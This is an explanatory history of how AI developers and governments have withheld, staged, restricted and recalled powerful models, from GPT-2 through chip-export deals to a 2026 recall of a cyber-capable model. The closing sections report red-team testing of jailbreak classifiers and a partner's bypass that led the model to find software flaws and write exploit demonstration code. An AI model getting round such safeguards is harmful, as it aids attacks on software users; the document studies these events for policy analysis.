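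In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's staff explained that they held back the larger models because they feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails, or automate abusive posts on social media. They used the intervals between releases to look for misuse and work with outside researchers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of these intervals as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt.

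OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" before it released the two largest versions. This was weak evidence that those versions were safe, because the company could not see what people did in private with a downloaded file and had not yet released its best model. A comparison of model sizes gave it a better argument. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version that OpenAI had already published.

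Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others complained that it was keeping the model from academics who could have studied its faults or learned to detect its output. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI held back the original for about two more months, although anyone could now download a model of that size.

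OpenAI never specified a test that GPT-2 had to pass or a safeguard that had to be finished before release. It released the model because it had become more confident, partly from what it had learned about good uses and from its partners. The company was also trying out a procedure that it expected to need for later models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed improving the process with a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who got early access. Under OpenAI's arrangement, outside testers might fear that the company would end their access if they published unflattering results.

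Staged release also requires the developer to keep the model's weights secret between stages. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through an online service before it published the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Structured access

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 as a paid online service. The researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers should normally deploy powerful models this way. A report or a piece of code is information, which recipients keep for good. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that an AI system is also a tool, which people can use without possessing it. The developer then has to restrict what users can do with the tool and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying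 it or working out how it was built. Shevlane thought developers could do both more easily with a model on their own servers than with software on the user's machine.

A developer can revoke structured access, so the decision to grant it matters less. But structured access also weakens the promise to share. OpenAI eventually released everything it had withheld of GPT-2, while a company that sells access may keep its model's weights private indefinitely, for commercial reasons as well as safety.

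Outside researchers then need the company's permission to study its models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends access programmes that would let academics, including social scientists and ethicists, study industry models they could not afford to build. It suggests common rules for these programmes, perhaps set through the National AI Research Resource, an American public scheme that gives researchers computing power. It leaves open how to choose the researchers fairly and who should watch for misuse.

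### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that a company should not decide who may examine its product. With the weights, any competent researcher can look for hidden faults, repeat a colleague's experiment years later, and publish without asking permission. Researchers can do much less of this through an online service, and the company can change or withdraw the model during a study.

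They also argue that publishing models helps competition. If only a few companies control the best models, those companies set the prices and rules for everyone else. Published models let others serve users whom the companies neglect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of language models such as BERT, which people can adapt to languages with too little written text to train a model from scratch.

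The third argument is that open models can help defenders. Security specialists often publish software flaws so that others can repair them, and people protecting hospitals or small businesses may need a capable model that they can run themselves. Attackers may also gain less from an open model than it seems. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with search engines and other tools. It found that most studies of misuse had not measured this.

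Opponents reply that some of these benefits do not require publication. A company can give trusted researchers deep access without giving everyone a copy, though this does not help researchers the company distrusts. The defensive argument is also stronger for software than for some other dangers. Shevlane and Allan Dafoe pointed out in 2020 that a software company can often release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but society cannot quickly make people less gullible or less vulnerable to a virus.

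The marginal-risk test is sound, but its result can change with each generation of models. GPT-2 added little to what a dishonest writer could already do, but that is almost no evidence about the risk from a model that can help with a cyberattack. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models well below the frontier, where the benefits are large and others have already released something similar.

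### Thresholds in company policies

In 2023 two AI companies published rules stating which safeguards they would need before deploying more dangerous models. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, which defined a series of "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act on its own.

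Anthropic would then have to protect the weights against theft by groups such as criminal gangs. It could deploy the model only if expert testers tried to defeat the safeguards and found no meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold, and to pause training if its safeguards were not ready.

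OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it was rated medium or lower in every area after safeguards. A group of staff would advise, the company's leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them.

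Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul that month to write or keep such policies. These policies suit models offered as a service much better than open-weight models, because a filter can lower a model's risk score only while the developer controls the model.

The two companies' policies improved on the Agreed Declaration of 1945 by naming both the danger that triggered the rule and the safeguard required. They were weaker on who should judge. The company usually wrote the test, ran it and interpreted the result, and it could rewrite the policy, as both companies have since done. A practical reason for this in 2023 was that few people outside the companies had the access or skill to test frontier models. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded that November, tested some models before release, but it needed the companies' consent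 and could not block a release. Drug companies also test their own products, but a regulator checks the results and can refuse approval.

Anthropic and OpenAI both left themselves room to change their rules in response to competitors. Anthropic's first policy allowed for loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

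### What ended each restraint

The table compares the cases by how clearly the holders had defined their condition for release, who could check whether it had been met, and whether someone else's release made it pointless.

| Case | Condition defined in advance | Check by outsiders | Overtaken by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Partly: the editors wanted a secure channel, but nobody specified it | They could see that no channel existed, but only selected experts saw the data | No |
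| Researchers' pause, 2012–2013 | No: only a period of 60 days, later extended | Nobody inspected the laboratories | No |
| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | Yes: adoption of a new policy | They could read the policy but not easily tell whether it had reduced the risk | No, though research with private or foreign money could continue |
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | Partners studied the model, but OpenAI decided | Yes, after six months |
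| Company policies of 2023 | Yes, but the company could change it | Mostly limited to what the company chose to show | Possible: open-weight models were less than a year behind in late 2025 |

The virologists could pause for a year partly because few laboratories did this work and their leaders knew one another. The 39 people who signed the announcement included many of the main potential rivals. OpenAI had no such group to coordinate with in 2019, when two graduates with borrowed computing power could match its best language model. Training a frontier model is now far too expensive for two graduates, so a pause would need fewer participants than in 2019. But those participants would be companies and governments competing for money and power, and a file leaked from any one of them could end the pause for all of them.

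## 2023–2026: offers of AI chips and access in return for safeguards

The company policies of 2023 set conditions for a firm's own releases. That same year, researchers began to design bargains between countries, in which only governments that regulated dangerous AI would receive chips, models or money. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. Since 2023, the US government has attached conditions to chip exports several times, but rarely the ones these researchers proposed.

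### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country might have to license any model trained with more than $10^{24}$ calculations, the firms that train such models, and any data centre with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country and could also refuse to sell that country chips.

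The idea comes largely from aviation. A United Nations agency sets safety standards for airlines and audits governments against them, but it can't ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration, however, can ban a country's airlines if that country's regulators fall short. Each importing country acts on its own, so a Security Council veto can't stop it.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that every member has to write them into its own law. Governments normally have to agree before they punish a violator, which they struggled to do over North Korea. Under this rule, the bans would apply unless governments agreed to let the violator off. However, if one very large market left, the others might drop their bans and leave too.

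Each country's own regulators would inspect the leading laboratories, and the IAIO would check the regulators. The IAIO would not inspect the laboratories itself because its staff might learn trade secrets and pass them on. This makes the scheme much easier to join, but it leaves countries such as the United States and China to judge their own companies. The plan also excludes AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could be certified even if its military trained AI without restriction.

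*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes controlling chip exports through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Bans on importing products designed with AI would be hard to apply, since a customs officer can't see which model was used to help design a product.

### Two versions of Atoms for Peace

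In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe took Eisenhower's programme as his model and proposed that member states make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits (particularly with poorer members), and to keep dangerous systems away from non-members. An international body would inspect members, members would assess one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services to monitor compliance. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips and software.

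O'Keefe warned that sharing benefits carelessly could destroy the bargain, because a recipient might take computing power and model weights, leave the agreement, and keep both. He wanted benefits that would help a recipient only while it stayed in the agreement, but acknowledged that nobody had yet designed them. He also said that nobody could write the full safety standard members would have to meet, because nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably controllable. He proposed to start by testing models for particular dangerous abilities and leaving harmless models alone.

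That October, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of offer in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing number of countries. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition.

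Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, but countries would receive benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, and he doesn't require them to meet any technical safeguard. A democracy with lax safety rules would apparently qualify, even though an autocracy with excellent ones would not.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the whole strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main reason was that a coalition racing to build AI more capable than people might well succeed before anyone knew how to control it. The entente would then have denied the technology to its rivals without having a safeguard of its own. Amodei would presumably reply that a lead gives the coalition time for safety work, but the lead helps only if the coalition actually slows down.

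### Sharing benefits without starting a race

In January 2025, Dennis, Manning and colleagues at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. The paper divided what a country could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. A country could offer any of these on the condition that the recipient joins a safety agreement.

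A supplier can easily revoke some of these benefits, such as online access and future payments. Chips in a foreign data centre are harder to recover, and published training methods cannot be taken back. A cautious supplier would therefore usually be least willing to share the benefits that do most to make a country independent.

A country that is behind in a race may stay out of it if it expects a good share of the winner's gains. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs 10, so racing is worth 10 on average. The leader promises it 15 for staying out. If the country thinks the leader is 50 per cent likely to keep the promise, the promise is worth 7.5 and the country will race. At 80 per cent, the promise is worth 12 and the country will stay out.

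Suppose the leader shares technology in advance and this raises the follower's chance of winning to 30 per cent. Racing is then worth 20 to the follower, so even a certain payment of 15 is too small. Dennis and colleagues warn of this effect, and add that a leader might break its promise once the recipient depends on it. Both problems are reasons to offer a possible rival money or supervised access rather than development know-how.

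*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) combined redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also covered what poorer countries would need to use what they received.

| Proposal | Offer | Condition | Judge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Free trade in AI goods, possibly including chips | A working national system for licensing frontier AI | An international body audits governments, and governments audit firms | Members stop buying AI goods and may stop selling chips |
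| O'Keefe | Chips, access to models, computing power, training or cash | Safety rules at home and no dangerous exports to non-members | International inspectors, fellow members and the intelligence services of powerful states | Expulsion and loss of chips and software |
| Amodei | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Support for the coalition's strategy; rivals give up competing | Not named, so in effect the coalition | No chips, and a militarily superior opponent |
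| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access to AI systems or money | Can include joining a safety agreement | Depends on the agreement | Loss of the benefits |

### What Washington asked for

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, companies and analysts and identified three approaches to American AI exports. Supporters of the strictest, which it called "control", wanted to keep potentially transformative AI within a few close allies.

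A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that combined export controls with conditional sharing. The rule divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. Most other countries were in a middle group, and each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

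A middle-group country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. The US Commerce Department would have decided who qualified. The conditions mostly concerned theft and diversion, and the department would not have tested whether the buyer's models were safe.

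The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. The chip quota would have limited how many such models a country could train, but it would not have stopped the country from training one. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about $10^{15}$ calculations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a country that put 50,000 of them in one place would reach $10^{26}$ calculations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

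On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule burdened American firms and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The administration negotiated with buyers separately instead of applying one published standard.

The largest deals were in the Gulf. That same week Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts. According to press reports, a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The old rule would have allowed a middle-group country a tenth of that number over nearly three years. In return, the Emirates promised to tighten their rules against diversion and invest in American data centres.

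Deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said the buyers had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but published few details, so outsiders could not judge whether the conditions were adequate.

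The United States also led Pax Silica, a framework mainly for securing supplies of minerals, chips and energy. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Getting both governments to join was a diplomatic achievement, but membership does not require a country to license or test frontier models. By late 2026, governments had created nothing like the IAIO.

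### The H200 and Congress

The terms for China had little to do with AI safety. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, the best chip of its previous generation, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing such sales by default and began reviewing each application. The exporter had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers and could not use the chips for military purposes.

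An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. It would check only that their performance matched the exporter's description, since a test before shipment can't show what a chip will do afterwards. Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

The Chinese government then hesitated to let its companies buy the chips. Nvidia told investors in late February 2026 that the US government had licensed small quantities, that it had earned nothing from them yet, and that it did not know whether China would let them in. The proposals for conditional sharing mostly rely on the recipient wanting the goods enough to accept the terms, but the Chinese government was reluctant even after the United States had loosened its terms.

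Some members of Congress wanted a condition that the government could check after a sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to report signs of diversion. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of that year. Another measure would have given American buyers first claim on scarce chips, but Congress left it out of its annual defence bill in December.

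In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips remotely through cloud services. That month, its Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a bill that would let Congress review and block large chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The bill would restore some of the power over sharing technology that Congress claimed in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

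### How far chips resemble uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan. Her argument is reasonable, but the review can't show how widely experts accept the comparison. She selected only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations from it, and writers who thought the comparison worthless had little reason to produce one.

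The analogy with nuclear technology works best for chips, because they are physical objects that a government can count and very few companies can make the best ones. Their production is also more concentrated than uranium mining ever was. O'Keefe reports that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

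Chips also suit a supplier that wants to keep some leverage. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of them, along with the buildings and electricity to run them, whereas a few people could carry the uranium for a bomb. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a customer that loses its supplier can keep using what it has but falls steadily behind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests strengthening this effect with chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence.

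But chips give off no radiation that inspectors could detect, and smuggling has been extensive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is nearly three times the quota that the January 2025 rule would have given a country in its middle group. The width of the range is as worrying as the middle estimate, because it suggests that governments had not been counting the chips.

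A more basic problem is that finished models can be copied. A supplier that controls every chip can slow the training of new models, but anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can skip the training. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel. A spy could steal a bomb design, but his government still had to make the plutonium. Running a stolen model still takes some chips, so chip controls limit how widely a thief can use it. The nuclear approach therefore applies much better to developing new frontier models than to the spread of existing ones.

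Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments owned the early nuclear plants. People usually cite this difference as an argument against the analogy, since companies have customers abroad and can lobby against controls at home. O'Keefe thinks the difference could help, because a government may find it easier to regulate its companies than to restrain its own weapons laboratories. That advantage disappears if national security agencies take over more of the work.

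Because AI chips have so many uses, a country that goes without them may lose productivity throughout its economy, whereas one that gives up enrichment can still buy reactor fuel and generate the same electricity. Losing access to chips is therefore a heavier penalty for breaking the rules, which should help deter violations. But withholding chips is also harder to justify to countries that have done nothing wrong.

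Finally, there is no agreed threshold for what counts as dangerous AI. Nuclear inspectors treat uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as a separate category, and the physics does not change. For AI, Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of $10^{24}$ calculations in 2023, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite $10^{25}$ as a typical starting point, and the rule of January 2025 used $10^{26}$. Even a correct threshold would soon be out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, matching a 2023 model that took $10^{24}$ calculations would take about $4\times 10^{22}$ three years later.

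Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold as methods improve. O'Keefe proposes testing the models themselves, which is closer to what governments care about, but tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Hatz adds that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree on the danger. A club can set a threshold for its own members without that agreement, but it will have trouble persuading a rival that the threshold is based on danger rather than commercial advantage.

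### Whether such clubs are fair

Rich countries would write the rules of most of these schemes and own most of what the schemes distribute, so a poor country may have no real choice about accepting the terms. Hatz cites the criticism that a club of technologically advanced states risks creating or worsening divisions between countries, as many states say the nuclear regime has done. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, start from the same imbalance and point out that rivalry between the United States and China already affects who gets the benefits of AI.

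Supporters reply that countries would be unequal without a bargain too, because companies and governments can withhold chips and models for any reason or none. Under a published standard, they argue, a country at least knows how to qualify. O'Keefe wants recipient states to help design the package from the beginning and to choose what they need. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier companies seats on the IAIO's board and let the IAIO monitor firms on behalf of governments that can't afford their own regulators.

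These are good answers to the complaint about who writes the rules, but they do less to prevent broken promises. A promise of chips would be hard to enforce, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful technology, and a seat on a board would not compel the United States to deliver any. Frontier states could make their promise more credible by paying part of it in advance to a fund they don't control, so that both sides would have something to lose.

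### Whether denial speeds up substitutes

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies have damaged progress towards an international safety framework. Critics of American chip export controls often add that the controls encourage China to make its own chips. Britain built its own atomic bomb after Congress ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Iran's enrichment programme was partly a hedge against losing Russian fuel.

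In September 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published a three-year plan for new AI chips, and Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an interest in getting the controls lifted, said his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. China's hesitation over Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that a buyer who has been cut off once may not want to depend on the supplier again.

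Supporters of the controls answer that China wanted its own chip industry long before they were imposed. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial plan the next year. The main American controls on AI chips date from October 2022. Controls also cover the machines for making chips, and Chinese manufacturers have had to work without ASML's most advanced equipment. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He too had a policy to defend, but low Chinese output would be consistent with the smuggling of chips into China.

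Both sides can be right, because denial can increase Chinese production and still leave China with fewer chips in total. Suppose that without controls China would buy 100 units of computing power a year and make 10. With controls it smuggles in 10 and makes 30, and its production grows by 50 per cent a year. Its total starts at 40 and takes three years to reach 110. It would take longer to catch up if China's foreign purchases would have grown without controls, and less time if smuggling increased. By then, the supplier has much less to offer in return for a safeguard.

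## 2026: frontier AI models withheld, released and recalled in the United States

Chip controls limit what other countries can build, but in 2026 Americans also began to argue about who should be able to use finished models. Between April and September, Anthropic kept one model from the public, the government forced the next one off the market three days after its launch, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release.

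### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Whoever finds such a flaw can fix it or use it to break into the program. Anthropic gave the model only to the members of Project Glasswing, for defensive work. The members were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

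In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted users to have models of the same class eventually. First it needed safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it would test these on a less risky model. As in the Agreed Declaration of 1945, the holder of the technology promised to share it later without saying how good the safeguards had to be. But Anthropic also shared the model immediately with people who could fix the flaws, so the delay was useful even if the safeguards never arrived. Willison thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

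Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* was more critical of the arrangement. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had powerful means of attacking almost all well-known software. Thieves also had a much stronger reason to steal the model's weights. Both complaints are arguments for letting someone other than Anthropic decide who gets the model, though not for giving it to everybody.

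On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other AI developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such models generally. A week later, Anthropic released a model with that level of capability to the public.

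### Voluntary review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), he had withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to devise a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, would decide which models reached that level. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted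 partners received it, and could choose those partners together with officials.

Trump's order thus named an evaluator, but only to measure how dangerous a model was. The order set no standard for safeguards and gave officials no power to block a release. One clause specifically ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing requirement. Because the test was classified, outsiders could not check the evaluator's work.

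Officials had until 1 August to finish. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed.

### The launch and recall of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic offered everyone Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which had fewer.

The most important safeguard in Fable 5 was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like harmful cyber work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably innocent, so a user who got slightly past the limit would usually still get help only with innocent work. This also meant more refusals for honest programmers. Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests and kept customers' data for 30 days so that staff could look for signs of misuse.

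According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. This may explain how it lacked adequate safeguards on 2 June but had them on 9 June. American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic alone decided that this was good enough.

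At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The National Law Review called this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the directive made no exception for friendly countries. It worked only because Anthropic offered structured access to the model and had not published its weights.

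### The government's account and the company's

Officials gave their side mostly through the press. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official thought Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about vulnerabilities and had damaged the government's trust.

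The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected first to the procedure, complaining that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no developer could release anything new.

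The company's other objection was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. This was an argument about marginal risk, the test that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had proposed for open models. The company tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

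Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models and described the tasks, so the government could repeat the test. The officials' claims were much harder to check. Still, even a minor bypass might reasonably have worried them, since it was one of the first to become known and the model had been public for only three days. The later lifting of the controls does not establish how serious the danger was, because officials would have lifted them after a few weeks if the danger had been small all along, and also if they had used the time to protect their own systems.

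Personal and political hostility between officials and Anthropic makes the government's motive harder to judge. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that relations had broken down earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Transformer argued that the government had in effect created a licensing system for frontier AI, which many safety advocates had wanted, but in the worst form. Officials had acted after the release, without an agreed threshold or formal test, against a company they already disliked.

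### What Anthropic promised, and who could check

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Under the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

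Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the President had signed an order ruling out mandatory approval.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier against the reported bypass and published a longer list of commitments.

| Step or promise | Who could check it | What would be hard to see |
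|---|---|---|
| Block the reported bypass | Government testers, by trying it many times | Whether other bypasses work |
| Give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards | The agencies that receive access | A model that Anthropic wrongly decides is not important enough |
| Tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse | Outside researchers who happen to find the same problem | Cases that appear only in Anthropic's own records |
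| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | The agencies | Whether the amount is enough, since Anthropic gave no figure |
| Work towards a shared industry standard | Anyone who can read the standard, once it exists | Whether Anthropic is trying, since there is no deadline |

The first of these had the best evidence. Anthropic said the new classifier succeeded against the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion reached the public through the company being tested, which made it less reliable, though CAISI could have contradicted a false report.

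A rate of 99 per cent also offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, the company might close the attacker's account, and it says the rare leaks do not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure also applies to only one known technique and is not evidence about new ones.

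Anthropic's promise to report misuse is the one most like nuclear accounting, but the government has nothing like the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use to check it. Anthropic holds the records of what its customers asked, so officials would mostly depend on someone else to discover a concealed incident, as Amazon's researchers had discovered the bypass.

The penalty, however, was unusually credible. Lutnick's letter warned that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the technology site Noqta. The government had just shown that it could remove the company's best product in an evening. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and had recently filed to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. A company in that position has good reason to keep officials happy, even where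 they cannot verify what it does. The threat of a penalty can therefore enforce commitments without much verification, but it could equally make a company give in to a bad demand.

Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which might have prevented the argument in June. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that other tools lacked, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to discover. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first two criteria. Someone would still have to decide which score justifies a recall. Anthropic drew up the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI models.

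### GPT-5.6 and government-approved customers

While Fable 5 was off the market, the government asked OpenAI to delay the public release of its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners that the government had approved, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*.

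Nobody published the criteria for approval. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received comments on it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The administration reportedly hoped that intelligence agencies would use the time to identify threats before hostile governments got the technology (Kundu, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from people defending computer systems and others.

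That month, OpenAI accepted the government's request and kept some of its customers. Anthropic, by the official's account, refused a similar request and lost all of its customers for those models. Other developers could see from this that agreeing early was to their advantage, but not what safeguards the government wanted.

### OpenAI's Astra models

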